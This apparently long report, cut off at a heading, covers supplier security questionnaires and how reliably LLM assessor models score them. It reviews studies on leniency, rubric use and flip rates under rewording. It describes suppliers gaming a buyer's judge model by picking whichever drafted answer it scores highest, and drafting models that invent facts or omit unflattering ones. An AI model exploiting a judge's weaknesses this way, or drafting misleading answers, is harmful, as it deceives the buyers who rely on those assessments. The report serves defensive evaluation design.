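In March 2022, the president of International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, signed an application to the insurer Travelers and a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). The $1 million policy began on 4 April. Ransomware hit ICS in May, and Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall, after claiming to require it for email, remote access to its network, and access to servers and other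 equipment.

No court decided whether that was true. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in late August both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, which left ICS without cover for the attack or anything else. Each side paid its own legal costs.

Travelers had a case because its form named the places where multi-factor authentication (MFA) had to be in use, and an investigator could compare each of them with ICS's network. If the form had asked only "Do you use multi-factor authentication?", ICS could have truthfully said yes, because it used MFA on its firewall.

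### Writing questions that someone can check

"Is there a process for reviewing access rights?" is a poor question because almost any company can say yes without lying. It is better to ask a factual question whose answer would be plainly true or false. The table shows five ways to do this.

| Ask for | Common question | Checkable question |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity with its denominator | Do you use endpoint detection software? | How many laptops, workstations and servers did you have on 1 March, and how many of them were running endpoint detection software? |
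| A date | Do you review user access rights periodically? | On what dates did you finish your last two reviews of user access rights? |
| A scope | Do you require multi-factor authentication? | Do all users, some users or no users need it for email, remote access, administrator accounts, backups and support tools? Answer for each. |
| A list of exceptions | Do you encrypt customer data? | Which systems hold customer data that you do not encrypt, and why? If there are none, who checked, and when? |
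| A named record | Do you test your backups? | What are the title, date and author of the record of your last test, and where do you keep it? |

**Quantities.** Endpoint detection software watches individual computers for signs of an attack. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each additional 25% of workstations and laptops covered was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company with full coverage is about 27% less likely to be breached than one with a quarter of its machines covered, yet both can say they use the software.

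The supplier chooses the denominator, so the buyer should ask how the supplier counted. A supplier that has 1,000 machines but lists only 900 in its inventory can install the software on those 900 and report 100%. The buyer should also keep the percentage instead of turning it back into a yes or no.

Asking for the dates of the last two reviews shows the interval between them as well as how recent the last one was. It also separates what a company did from what it plans to do. The patching question in the Marsh McLennan questionnaire was about the company's *target*, which a company can set and then miss every month. A stricter version would be: "For high-severity flaws with a patch released last quarter, how many days did you take to install each patch?" This version also avoids showing the supplier which answer passes, as "within 7 days" on the form would.

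**Scope.** The buyer should list the systems, as Travelers did, because a supplier that chooses the scope will tend to describe the part it knows best. The three MFA questions in the claims analysis support this, since only companies that said yes to all of them had clearly fewer claims. Companies that say yes can still differ in the quality of their MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly all companies in Marsh McLennan's data now use MFA, so its scope and strength matter more than whether a company has it. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other types, so a buyer could add a column for the type.

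**Exceptions.** Almost every large company has some old system that breaks its own rules. A form that allows only yes or no pushes an honest respondent to answer yes despite the exception. Asking for a list of exceptions makes it normal to admit a gap, and a respondent who writes "none" has made a much stronger claim than one who writes "yes, we encrypt customer data". Buyers need to treat an honest list fairly, because suppliers will soon stop listing exceptions if the assessor model marks down every supplier that does.

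A questionnaire can ask for the title and date of a record that supports an answer. Naming the record takes a minute if it exists. The buyer can ask to see a few records, chosen at random, and need not read the rest. A supplier could forge a record, but most wrong answers in an ordinary questionnaire probably come from people who never checked, and having to name a record makes them check.

The hospital group could have combined all five rules in one question: "List every system through which your staff can open our employees' data. For each, give the date of the last access review, the number of accounts, the number you reviewed, any you left out, and the name of the record." The sales engineer could not have answered this after a quick chat with a colleague. The supplier would have had to list the support tool with no date beside it, or leave it out and give an answer that the hospital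 could later show to be false.

It also helps to accept "we don't know" as an answer and to ask who supplied each fact. Otherwise the person filling in the form has to guess, and the buyer can't tell which answers are guesses.

Questions like these take longer to answer, and many suppliers already fail to reply, so a buyer can't sensibly rewrite all 260 questions of the CAIQ in this way. The claims figures suggest that a yes-or-no question is enough where almost every company has a control and its absence is dangerous, as with secure settings, because it will catch the few who admit they lack it. They also suggest that detailed questions are worth the effort for controls that many companies have only in part, such as MFA, endpoint detection and access reviews.

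The evidence for the rules is indirect. Marsh McLennan's figures show that the extent of a control is related to later breaches, but not that suppliers will report that extent truthfully. A respondent willing to bluff can write "97%" as easily as "yes", but the percentage gives the buyer an answer that somebody could prove wrong.

### Answers drafted by AI

Suppliers can now use a language model for much of this writing. *CTRAG* (2026) describes a system that treats each regulatory control as a question. The system adds context from the company's documents to the question, finds the relevant passages and has a model write an answer from them. In one example, the documents are an information security policy, an incident response procedure and a 2023 annual security review.

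The choice of documents matters because a policy shows what employees are supposed to do. If it says that managers review access rights every quarter, a model will naturally answer "Yes, every quarter", even if the last review took place two years ago. A busy person might give the same answer, but might at least know that the reviews had stopped.

If many suppliers answer from their policies, a yes is even weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 98% of suppliers with access reviews said yes, as did 80% of those without. Nearly every company has a policy that mentions reviews, so drafting tools might raise the second figure to 95%. If the buyer put the probability that a supplier does the reviews at 60% before reading the form, a yes would then raise it to only 61%, rather than 65%.

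Drafting tools can also make answers better. A model with access to the actual review records could find the engineer's form from March, give the date and flag that the support tool was missing. It would do this for every question, including those late in a long questionnaire, when a person's attention might lapse. The benefit depends on whether the supplier connects the tool to its records or only to its policies, and on whether a knowledgeable employee reads the draft.

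An employee's review is especially important when the model starts with very little information. In one example from the IBM prototype, Daly and colleagues gave the model a sentence or two about analysing a client's documents. It listed the expected inputs, including requests for proposals and meeting notes, all of which the statement had already mentioned. Until the employee corrects or adds something, the completed form contains no information about the project beyond that statement and the model's general knowledge, however long the form is.

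When one model writes the answers and another reads them, the chain from facts to verdict gains a link. Write D for the supplier's documents. If nobody at the supplier adds anything to the draft, the chain is:

F → D → A → V

and the data-processing inequality gives:

I(F; V) ≤ I(F; A) ≤ I(F; D)

Answers that a model drafts from a supplier's documents can't contain more information about the supplier than the documents do, and may well contain less, because the model leaves out whatever seems unimportant or unflattering. A buyer with a capable assessor model may therefore do better to ask for the documents. People used to need the questionnaire as a summary because they had no time to read forty documents per supplier, but a model can read them all. Suppliers may refuse to send confidential records, though, and any document they wrote is still a self-report.

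The supplier's and buyer's models may also make the same mistakes. If both parties use the same model, it may misinterpret a requirement, write an answer that misses the point, and then accept that answer when reviewing it for the buyer. A supplier can exploit the similarity by having a model write ten versions of a truthful answer, scoring each with the model it expects the buyer to use, and sending the one that scores highest. Polished writing and consistency between pages once suggested that somebody had been careful with the form, but both now take almost no effort to produce.

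Buyers can limit the damage by asking whether each answer came from a policy, a record of something that happened, or a named person who confirmed it. The checkable questions also help, because a policy that calls for quarterly reviews doesn't contain the date of the last review or the number of accounts closed. A drafting model that has only the policy must leave those fields blank or make something up, and a supplier that sends an invented date takes a risk that a vague yes would avoid.

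### Why buyers should keep the questionnaire

Questionnaires have many weaknesses, but buyers still need them to learn about practices that a scan cannot show, such as whether a company trains its staff, tests its backups or reviews access to an internal tool. Lee argues for something close to replacing questionnaires with scans and ratings, with suppliers publishing continuously updated evidence that any customer can see. That would be better where such evidence exists.

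Questionnaires take many hours of staff time, but site visits take more and also require the supplier's cooperation. About a third of the programmes in the 2020 survey carried out on-site assessments, and most of those did so for fewer than a tenth of their suppliers. For the remaining suppliers, the realistic choice is between a questionnaire, a scan and no assessment. Firms in the survey that combined questionnaires with ratings or other methods were more confident in the results than firms that used questionnaires alone.

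A completed form also creates a record. Travelers could point to a signed statement about particular systems. Without one, it could have complained only that its customer had fallen short of expectations. A hospital that discovers the forgotten accounts after a breach could similarly point to the answer it was given, if it had asked a specific question and kept the reply.

Finally, being asked leads some companies to improve. In ProcessUnity's survey, 82% of organisations said that suppliers completed at least some of the required fixes before starting work, though few completed nearly all of them. Insurers may have had a larger effect. Marsh McLennan reports that they now require certain controls as a minimum for cover. Some also give applicants feedback. For example, a company that fills in AIG's British application form can ask for a report on its own cyber risk, whether or not it buys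 a policy. The near-universal use of MFA may be partly due to this pressure, though fear of ransomware probably contributed too, and the MFA figures come from companies' own answers.

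## How accurately models score answers when the answers are taken as true

After a supplier returns the questionnaire, the buyer's assessor model scores the answers. To test how well a model does this, researchers assume the answers are true, have experts score the same text, and compare the results. Most of the difference then comes from judgement, because the model and the experts have the same information about the respondent.

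### A test on the EU AI Act

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the EU AI Act in *AIReg-Bench*. Companies publish almost none of the technical documentation that the Act requires, so the team had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts of it for fictional high-risk systems. The systems had eight uses, including exam proctoring, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Each excerpt covered one article of the Act, such as the one on risk management, data governance or human oversight. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation that the text would show but not name.

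The instructions ruled out violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation, so each excerpt is meant to be a true and fairly complete account of an imaginary system. This makes the benchmark a good test of judgement, but it doesn't test whether a model notices vague or incomplete answers, which are common in supplier questionnaires.

Six legally trained experts in regulation took part, and three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions, but unlike the experts, they could not look things up. The table compares five of the models with the median of the three experts' ratings.

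| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Mean difference from experts | Scored higher than experts | Scored lower than experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

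Cohen's kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance. The weighted version in the table squares each difference, so a score two points from the experts' counts four times as much as a score one point away:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure is the result of shuffling the model's scores among the excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 means its squared differences were about 14% of the chance figure. It matched the experts' median score exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and was within one point on all but seven.

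Rank correlation only measures whether the model and the experts put the excerpts in the same order. A model that gave every excerpt one point more than the experts did would still have a perfect rank correlation. This is how GPT-4o could rank the excerpts slightly better than GPT-5 while being far more lenient. A buyer could still use o3 mini to decide which documents to read first, but not which ones pass.

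On average, five of the ten models scored answers higher than the experts did and five scored them lower, so a buyer can't correct for a model's leniency or strictness without first measuring it.

### How far the experts agreed with each other

Comparing models with experts is less reliable when the experts disagree with each other. Marino and colleagues measured agreement among their lawyers with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for several raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their alpha was 0.651, which the team called moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two lawyers, one who scored about 0.9 points too low on average and one who scored 0.6 too high. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786.

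The three lawyers disagreed most when they judged a credit-scoring system against the article on risk management, giving it scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would be four points off even though one of the lawyers gave the same score.

The median of three experts' scores is an easier target than any single lawyer's scores because it removes most of one person's severity or generosity, so a model could match it more closely than the experts matched each other. For a fairer comparison, Marino and colleagues tested whether a model could replace one of the experts. A model passed if its scores were at least as close to the other experts' scores as the replaced expert's scores were. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

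### What newer models have changed

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models with stronger ones. *EADC* (2026) reports how well 24 newer models found compliance risks, including some that are hard to spot. GPT 5.5, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored above the human baseline overall. Several others, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, did substantially worse than those three.

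In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used a rubric to judge whether other models' responses respected the norms of research integrity. Three people applied the same rubric to 1,000 of the responses. The two models agreed with the human majority at kappas of 0.857 and 0.868. That task is simpler than applying the AI Act, and a clear rubric probably helped both the people and the models.

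Models seem to have improved most at finding violations. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance and planted breaches of the company's guidelines in them. GPT-4o caught 51 to 57% of the breaches, depending on the industry, GPT-5 caught 78 to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91 to 95%. The team had kept the breaches that an earlier judge model missed, so ordinary ones should be easier to catch.

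Even Gemini 3 Pro got every turn right in only about half of the conversations, which averaged 17 turns. Small error rates add up in the same way on a questionnaire. If a model judged each answer correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 260 questions of the CAIQ right only 7% of the time.

### Supplier answers rated by practitioners

For supplier questionnaires, the closest evidence is an experiment by Pinto and colleagues, in which five models and 50 practitioners rated a fictional company's answers to 18 questions. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. The models' average risk rating was 1.94 out of 10, and the practitioners' was 3.60. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.81, so the models and practitioners largely agreed on which answers were most worrying.

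A gap of 1.66 points can change most decisions. If the hospital group treated any answer rated below 3 as low risk, 15 of the 18 answers would pass based on the models' average ratings, but only one would pass based on the practitioners'.

The most instructive answer is the one about the software inventory, which claims "comprehensive control" but admits to about 85% coverage and updates by hand. The practitioners gave this answer an average of 5.5, their highest rating for any of the 18. The models gave it these ratings:

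| Gemini | ChatGPT | Llama | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Each model gave this answer its highest or second-highest risk rating, so the praise did not hide the missing 15%. Gemini rated the answer slightly riskier than the people did, and ChatGPT's rating was close to their average. The ratings from Llama, DeepSeek and Claude were fairly low in absolute terms.

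A company that has not listed all its software can't easily know that it has listed 85% of it. The manual updates evidently miss some software, or coverage would be higher. What is missing also matters, since an unlisted remote-access tool is far more dangerous than an unlisted drawing program. Experience seems to have helped people see these problems. Senior and specialist staff rated the answer 6.2 on average, while other staff rated it 4.3, the widest gap between the two groups on any question.

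The models and the practitioners differed most on answers in which the supplier admitted almost no weaknesses. The supplier said its hardware inventory covered about 98% of its equipment and it had a secure configuration process for all systems. The models rated these answers at 1.2 and 1.3 on average, while the practitioners gave both 3.7. Little in the text of the answers justifies a 3.7. The practitioners may have doubted the answers because they had seen many like them, while the models accepted them as true. Pinto and colleagues did not instruct either group on whether to believe the supplier.

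If that is the explanation, the models seem lenient partly because of a disagreement about suppliers' honesty, not their security. Telling the model to be stricter would then also lower the scores of suppliers whose answers are true. The buyer would do better to let the model score the answers as written, then discount the scores according to how often the buyer's own checks have found such answers to be false.

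The experiment can't show who was right, because the supplier is fictional and has no breach record to check the scores against. The practitioners also disagreed widely among themselves, with a typical standard deviation of 2.44 points on each question. Whether a model counts as lenient depends on which practitioners it is compared with. The less senior practitioners averaged 3.12, close to ChatGPT's 2.92. Pinto and colleagues write that every model differed significantly from this group, but by their own figures the difference for ChatGPT was not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

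### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A model can agree with the experts without using the rule it was given. To test this, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, had five models decide whether cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy complied with the rule. They then left each case unchanged but deleted the rule, swapped it for one from a different area, or negated it by turning "must" into "must not".

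Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of the verdicts, negating it changed 7.0%, and swapping it changed 8.2%. But four of the models were about 90 to 92% accurate with the real rule and stayed within four points of that without any rule.

Perhaps most of the cases were easy enough that a model trained on a lot of writing about data protection could identify a violation without the text of the law. Sadhu and colleagues looked for cases that a model judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. Out of nearly 4,000 cases, they found between 94 and 187 of these for each of the four models. On these cases, swapping the rule changed 73 to 100% of the verdicts. This supports the idea that models use the rule when they need it, but the test is partly circular because the team selected cases where removing the rule had changed the verdict.

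The results for negated rules are harder to explain. When a rule is changed to forbid what it once required, a model that follows the text should often reverse its verdict, but the models rarely did. One possible reason is that the standard prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the important clause. The models were also small or old by current standards, and the largest was Llama 3.3 70B. In a further test on contract clauses, where the link between rule and document is closer, the same model changed 32% of its verdicts. GPT-4o relied on the rule to some degree in the test by Marino and colleagues. Its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when they withheld the text of the AI Act.

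The risk for a buyer is that a model will misjudge answers when a requirement differs from common practice. Suppose the hospital requires monthly access reviews and a supplier says it does them quarterly. Quarterly reviews are common, so a model that relies on its general knowledge may pass the supplier. The hospital can test for this by taking an answer that meets the requirement, tightening the requirement until the answer no longer meets it, and checking that the verdict changes.

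Sadhu and colleagues also told the models to quote the most relevant clause before deciding. No model improved significantly on the cases where the rule had seemed to matter least, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, became 2.8 points less accurate on them.

The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, is a safety filter that Meta built to sort content into 14 fixed categories. When the team gave it regulations in place of a category, it answered "compliant" almost every time and was right in 51% of cases. A ready-made safety filter may therefore not be able to check compliance.

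### Where leniency comes from

Models that judge others' work often accept good work but miss the faults in bad work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback on 366 Python programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the bad answers. If 90% of a buyer's answers are satisfactory, a model that accepts 96% of those but misses 75% of the unsatisfactory ones is right 89% of the time.

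Models may also mistake a description of a check for the check itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a solution to a mathematics problem that included a false claim that an exhaustive test had shown a certain number to be prime. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the auditor, accepted this claim. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. An assessor model could make the same mistake with a statement such as "we test our backups every quarter", which it cannot check by arithmetic.

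A model's earlier work in the same conversation can also affect how it scores answers. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave models mathematical solutions that people had confirmed as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some runs, the conversation already included the model auditing and then repairing a different solution. In others, it included an unrelated exchange of the same length. The false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower after the audit and repair, for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions.

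To find out whether the models raised fewer false alarms because they judged solutions better or because they objected less readily, the researchers also tested them on solutions with known errors. The models caught 0.3 to 1.6 points fewer of these after the episode. The researchers found a clearly higher threshold for objecting but no detectable improvement in telling good solutions from bad. The higher threshold helped here because the models had been raising many false alarms, but it would do harm in a model that already misses most problems.

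It is uncertain how far this applies to compliance work, because the tasks were mathematical and the models were open ones of modest size. The researchers had also dropped two models at the start because changes in their instructions hardly affected them, and one of these became slightly stricter after the episode. Still, a tool that scores a supplier's form, suggests corrections and scores the form again should do the second scoring in a new conversation, since this is an easy precaution.

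Marino and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o less lenient by asking for scores that were "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair", the wording in their normal prompt.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Mean difference from experts | Average size of error | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous but fair | +0.458 | 0.558 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| Harsh but fair | +0.125 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.791 |

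The harsh prompt removed most of the leniency on average because scores that were too low now cancelled out scores that were too high, but the typical score ended up further from the experts'. Rank correlation also fell, so the model had not lowered every score by the same amount and had often been harsh on the wrong excerpts. When a model ranks answers well but scores them too generously, raising the pass mark is safer than changing the prompt.

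### Writing a rubric for each question

The evidence favours giving the model one narrow task at a time. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand and found that the most common was applying the wrong guideline to a turn, which accounted for 57% of the errors on compliant turns and 70% of the errors on violations. A model given a whole security standard and questionnaire can easily make the same mistake, so it should instead receive one question, the answer, any other relevant answers, and the requirement that applies.

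The rubric should split the requirement into parts that the model can judge separately. For each part, the model chooses one of four verdicts:

- **Met:** the answer states facts that satisfy the requirement.
- **Partly met:** the answer states facts that satisfy some of it.
- **Not met:** the answer states facts that contradict it.
- **Not shown:** the answer doesn't contain enough to decide.

Applied to the software inventory, with requirements that the hospital might set, this gives:

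| Requirement | What the answer states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory covers all software | About 85% | Partly met |
| Staff update it at least monthly | They update it "regularly", by hand | Not shown |
| Someone reviews software that is not on the list | Nothing | Not shown |

The phrase "comprehensive control" has no effect on any of these verdicts, whereas it could affect a single rating from 0 to 10.

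A numerical scale has no place for the verdict "not shown". On the five-point scale of the AI Act benchmark, a 3 could mean that a system is borderline or that the reader can't tell from the answer. The difference matters because a borderline supplier needs to improve something, while a supplier whose answer is unclear may only need to add a sentence. "Regularly reviewed", the answer that earned the hospital's supplier a rating of 2, would be marked "not shown", and the supplier would be asked for the dates and systems. The buyer can treat "not shown" as "not met" if the supplier doesn't reply, but doing so from the start will reject some good suppliers for writing badly.

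Four defined verdicts also avoid a known weakness of scales. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models' scores clustered near the middle of the scale. In the supplier experiment, they clustered near the low end instead. In either case, it is hard to tell a 4 from a 5 when neither is defined.

The model should quote the words in the answer that support each verdict. Sadhu and colleagues instead tested having models quote the rule. Quoting the answer may not make the model more accurate, but it lets a reviewer check a verdict in seconds and see when a "met" depends on a phrase like "industry best practice".

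Ordinary software can then combine the verdicts by a fixed formula, for example by rejecting any supplier that lacks multi-factor authentication on administrator accounts. Models are less dependable at weighing many controls together. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) compared models' rankings of sets of defences against simulated attacks with a mathematical calculation of the risk. In complex cases, the models sometimes ranked a nearly optimal set of defences far below the best one.

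### Running the model more than once

The same model can give different verdicts on the same text, so Pinto and colleagues averaged the scores from their five runs. When the model chooses from a fixed set of verdicts instead, the buyer can take the most common one and send the answer to a person when the runs disagree.

Repeating the scoring removes only random variation and doesn't correct a model's consistent leniency. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judge models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

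Adding a different model helps more, but shared biases limit the gain. In the AI Act test, GPT-4o and o3 mini agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87, higher than either one's agreement with the experts (0.775 and 0.624). Both were lenient, largely on the same excerpts. The two judges in *SciIntBench* also agreed more with each other (0.942) than with people. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which used models to score countries' politics, therefore treats agreement between models as a sign of reliability, not accuracy.

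Disagreement between judge models is often more useful than agreement. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) recommends passing a case to a person when specialised judge models disagree about a regulatory criterion, instead of averaging their judgements. Jain and colleagues go further and let a minority of models veto an answer. This makes sense where models tend to accept too many answers, because a rejection is then more likely to be right than an acceptance.

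### Calibrating the model against experts

To calibrate an assessor model, the buyer compares the model's verdicts on a sample of answers with those of the buyer's own experts and corrects for the difference. The experts should work separately, use the same rubric and take the answers as true. If they doubt the answers, the comparison will reflect their suspicion as well as their judgement, as may have happened in the supplier experiment.

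One expert is not enough to check a model's scores. With the spread of ratings that Pinto and colleagues found, the standard error on the ten-point scale would be about 1.4 points for the average of three practitioners and still 0.8 for the average of ten. A rubric should narrow the spread considerably. If three experts still can't agree on a question, the buyer needs to rewrite the question or the rubric before concluding that the model scored it wrongly.

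The sample must contain plenty of bad answers, because the rate at which the model passes them is the most important figure. Suppose the experts fail 50 answers and the model passes five of those. The estimated rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If only one answer in ten is bad, the experts would have to read about 500 to find 50. Writing bad answers for the sample is quicker. Marino and colleagues did this but left out vague and incomplete answers, which the sample should also include.

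With the two error rates in hand, the buyer can correct the model's overall pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the method. Let *p* be the share of answers that the model passes, *a* the share of good answers that it passes, and *b* the share of bad answers that it passes. The estimated share of good answers is then:

(p − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the model passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones, and 60% of all the answers in this year's forms. The estimated share of good answers is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, or half. By that estimate, a quarter of the answers that passed should have failed.

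Jain and colleagues used a small set of human-labelled examples to model each judge's bias, and estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, twice as accurately as their best combination of 14 models. This kind of correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which answers were wrong. To catch those, the buyer can raise the pass mark on the questions where the model is lenient, or have a person read every pass on the few controls that matter most.

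A calibration is valid only for the model, prompt and rubric that the buyer tested. When the provider releases a new version, the buyer should run the same sample again, since the new model may be lenient on different questions or too strict. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 was sometimes too strict, enforcing requirements that no guideline contained, and sometimes too lenient, accepting behaviour that only resembled what the guideline required. Calibration also does not test whether the model would score the same facts differently if they were worded differently, because the experts and the model read only one version of each answer.

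## How far wording alone changes the verdict, and how to test for it

An assessor model might approve a supplier's answer that opens with the 85% of its software it lists, but reject an answer with the same facts that opens with the missing 15%. Researchers measure this with the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the framing changes.

No published experiment appears to have measured a flip rate for suppliers' security answers. The evidence comes from other texts in which people or companies describe their own work or case, so applying it to security questionnaires is an inference. In all of these experiments, as in a supplier assessment, a model judges a party from that party's own words. But a security question often has a definite requirement behind it, such as a monthly review, so wording may matter less.

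### Reworded answers to a climate questionnaire

The closest test, *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), used real answers to a corporate questionnaire. Companies report their climate targets each year to CDP, an organisation that publishes an "A-List" of the best performers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the answers of 100 companies that were not on the list to make them sound greener, then scored every version from 1 to 5.

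| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | |
| Rewritten, keeping the facts and the length | 3.20 | +0.24 |
| Rewritten, keeping the facts | 3.52 | +0.56 |
| Rewritten without limits | 3.59 | +0.63 |

One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. When GPT-4o-mini had to keep the facts and the length, it stated the same target in fluent English. When it could write more, it added that the company was already installing energy-efficient technology, although the instructions still ruled out presenting plans as completed actions. When it had no restrictions, it also claimed that the company had achieved a 10% cut.

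The increase of 0.24 is therefore the best estimate of the effect of wording alone. The estimate is rough because the model sometimes invented facts despite the instructions and sometimes replaced useful details with general phrases. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model.

An increase of 0.24 is only 6% of the scale, but most scores were close together, around 3 and 4. On Chuang and colleagues' measure, the gap between the scores of A-List companies and other companies shrank by about a third, from 0.17 to 0.11. The answers with the lowest original scores gained the most.

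### Rewritten résumés

Wording had a much larger effect in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), which tested résumés rewritten without changing the candidates' qualifications. Chen and Xiao used a US database of occupations to invent 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 jobs.

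Each candidate had five résumés. One used ordinary bullet points. The others added repetition, turned the bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI writing tool would, or imitated the damage from software extracting text from a document. An automatic check rejected five of the 510 résumés.

Six small open models scored each résumé separately against the job's requirements. For each pair of candidates for the same job, Chen and Xiao noted which one scored higher, then repeated the comparison with both résumés in one of the other styles. Depending on the model, 28.5% to 45.6% of these decisions changed. Llama 3.1 8B picked the stronger candidate most often, 78.1% of the time, but 29.6% of its decisions still changed.

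### What counts as a flip

These percentages depend on how Chen and Xiao define a decision. If two candidates have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, then:

decision = sign(s₁ − s₂)

The result is +1 if the first candidate scores higher, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they tie. Suppose two candidates both score 70, and their rewritten résumés score 71 and 70. The result changes from 0 to +1, which counts as a flip, although only one score moved, by one point. If the scores go from 90 and 40 to 70 and 60, the result stays +1, so there is no flip, although each score moved by 20 points.

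About a fifth of the comparisons had no right answer, because Chen and Xiao had designed the two candidates to be equal. Six candidates make 15 pairs, and in three of those pairs both candidates have the same level, skills and years of experience. A model that prefers one candidate in such a pair must do so for an irrelevant reason, and a new style can easily reverse that preference.

Small models are especially bad at recognising when two candidates are equally qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording and demographic cues, and let them choose neither. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 chose neither candidate 98% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 18% of the time. Even the better models had trouble with nearly equal candidates. GPT-5 picked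 the stronger candidate in 98 to 99% of pairs that differed by three qualifications, but in only 83 to 90% of pairs that differed by one.

Ties between candidates can't explain all the flips Chen and Xiao found. Even if every tie flipped, about 11% of the other comparisons must also have flipped for the most stable model, and about 32% for the least stable. Many of these may have been between a borderline candidate and a slightly better one, but they still had a right answer.

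A flip is not necessarily an error, since the new decision may be the correct one. Chen and Xiao gave both candidates the same style, so their flip rate doesn't show how much one candidate would gain by polishing a résumé while the other did nothing. They also don't report how often a decision changes when a model scores the same two résumés again, so some of the flips may be random.

The flip rate also varied with the type of rewriting. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a published breakdown, it was 47% for damaged text, 40% for polished prose, 38% for paragraphs and 25% for added repetition. Answers typed into a web form don't have extraction damage, so the other three figures are more relevant to a supplier questionnaire.

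### Rewritten complaints

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, found far fewer changes when models decided what banks should do about customers' complaints. He took 1,000 real complaints from a US government database and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, meant to match writers of different ages, places, education levels and social positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and compensation, as did a third system, Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text.

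When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, one received compensation and the other didn't in 3.8% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6 to 3.3% for Jev. Some of this variation was random, since GPT-4o-mini changed its decision among the three possible outcomes 2.8% of the time when it judged identical texts again on a later day.

A respondent who could test all 36 styles on the assessor's model would have many more chances to change the outcome than the 3.8% or 6.3% suggests. With GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints received compensation in some styles but not in others, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

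Priest also changed the facts, to check that the systems responded to them. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference between the effects of these two edits was 49 to 387 times the largest average difference between groups of writing styles, depending on the system.

This comparison suggests there is little favouritism on average. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but compensation rates differed by at most half a percentage point between any two groups. The comparison is much weaker evidence about how style affects an individual complaint. If a formal style helps one customer and hurts another by the same amount, the effects cancel in the average, even though style affected both decisions.

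### Why the figures differ so much

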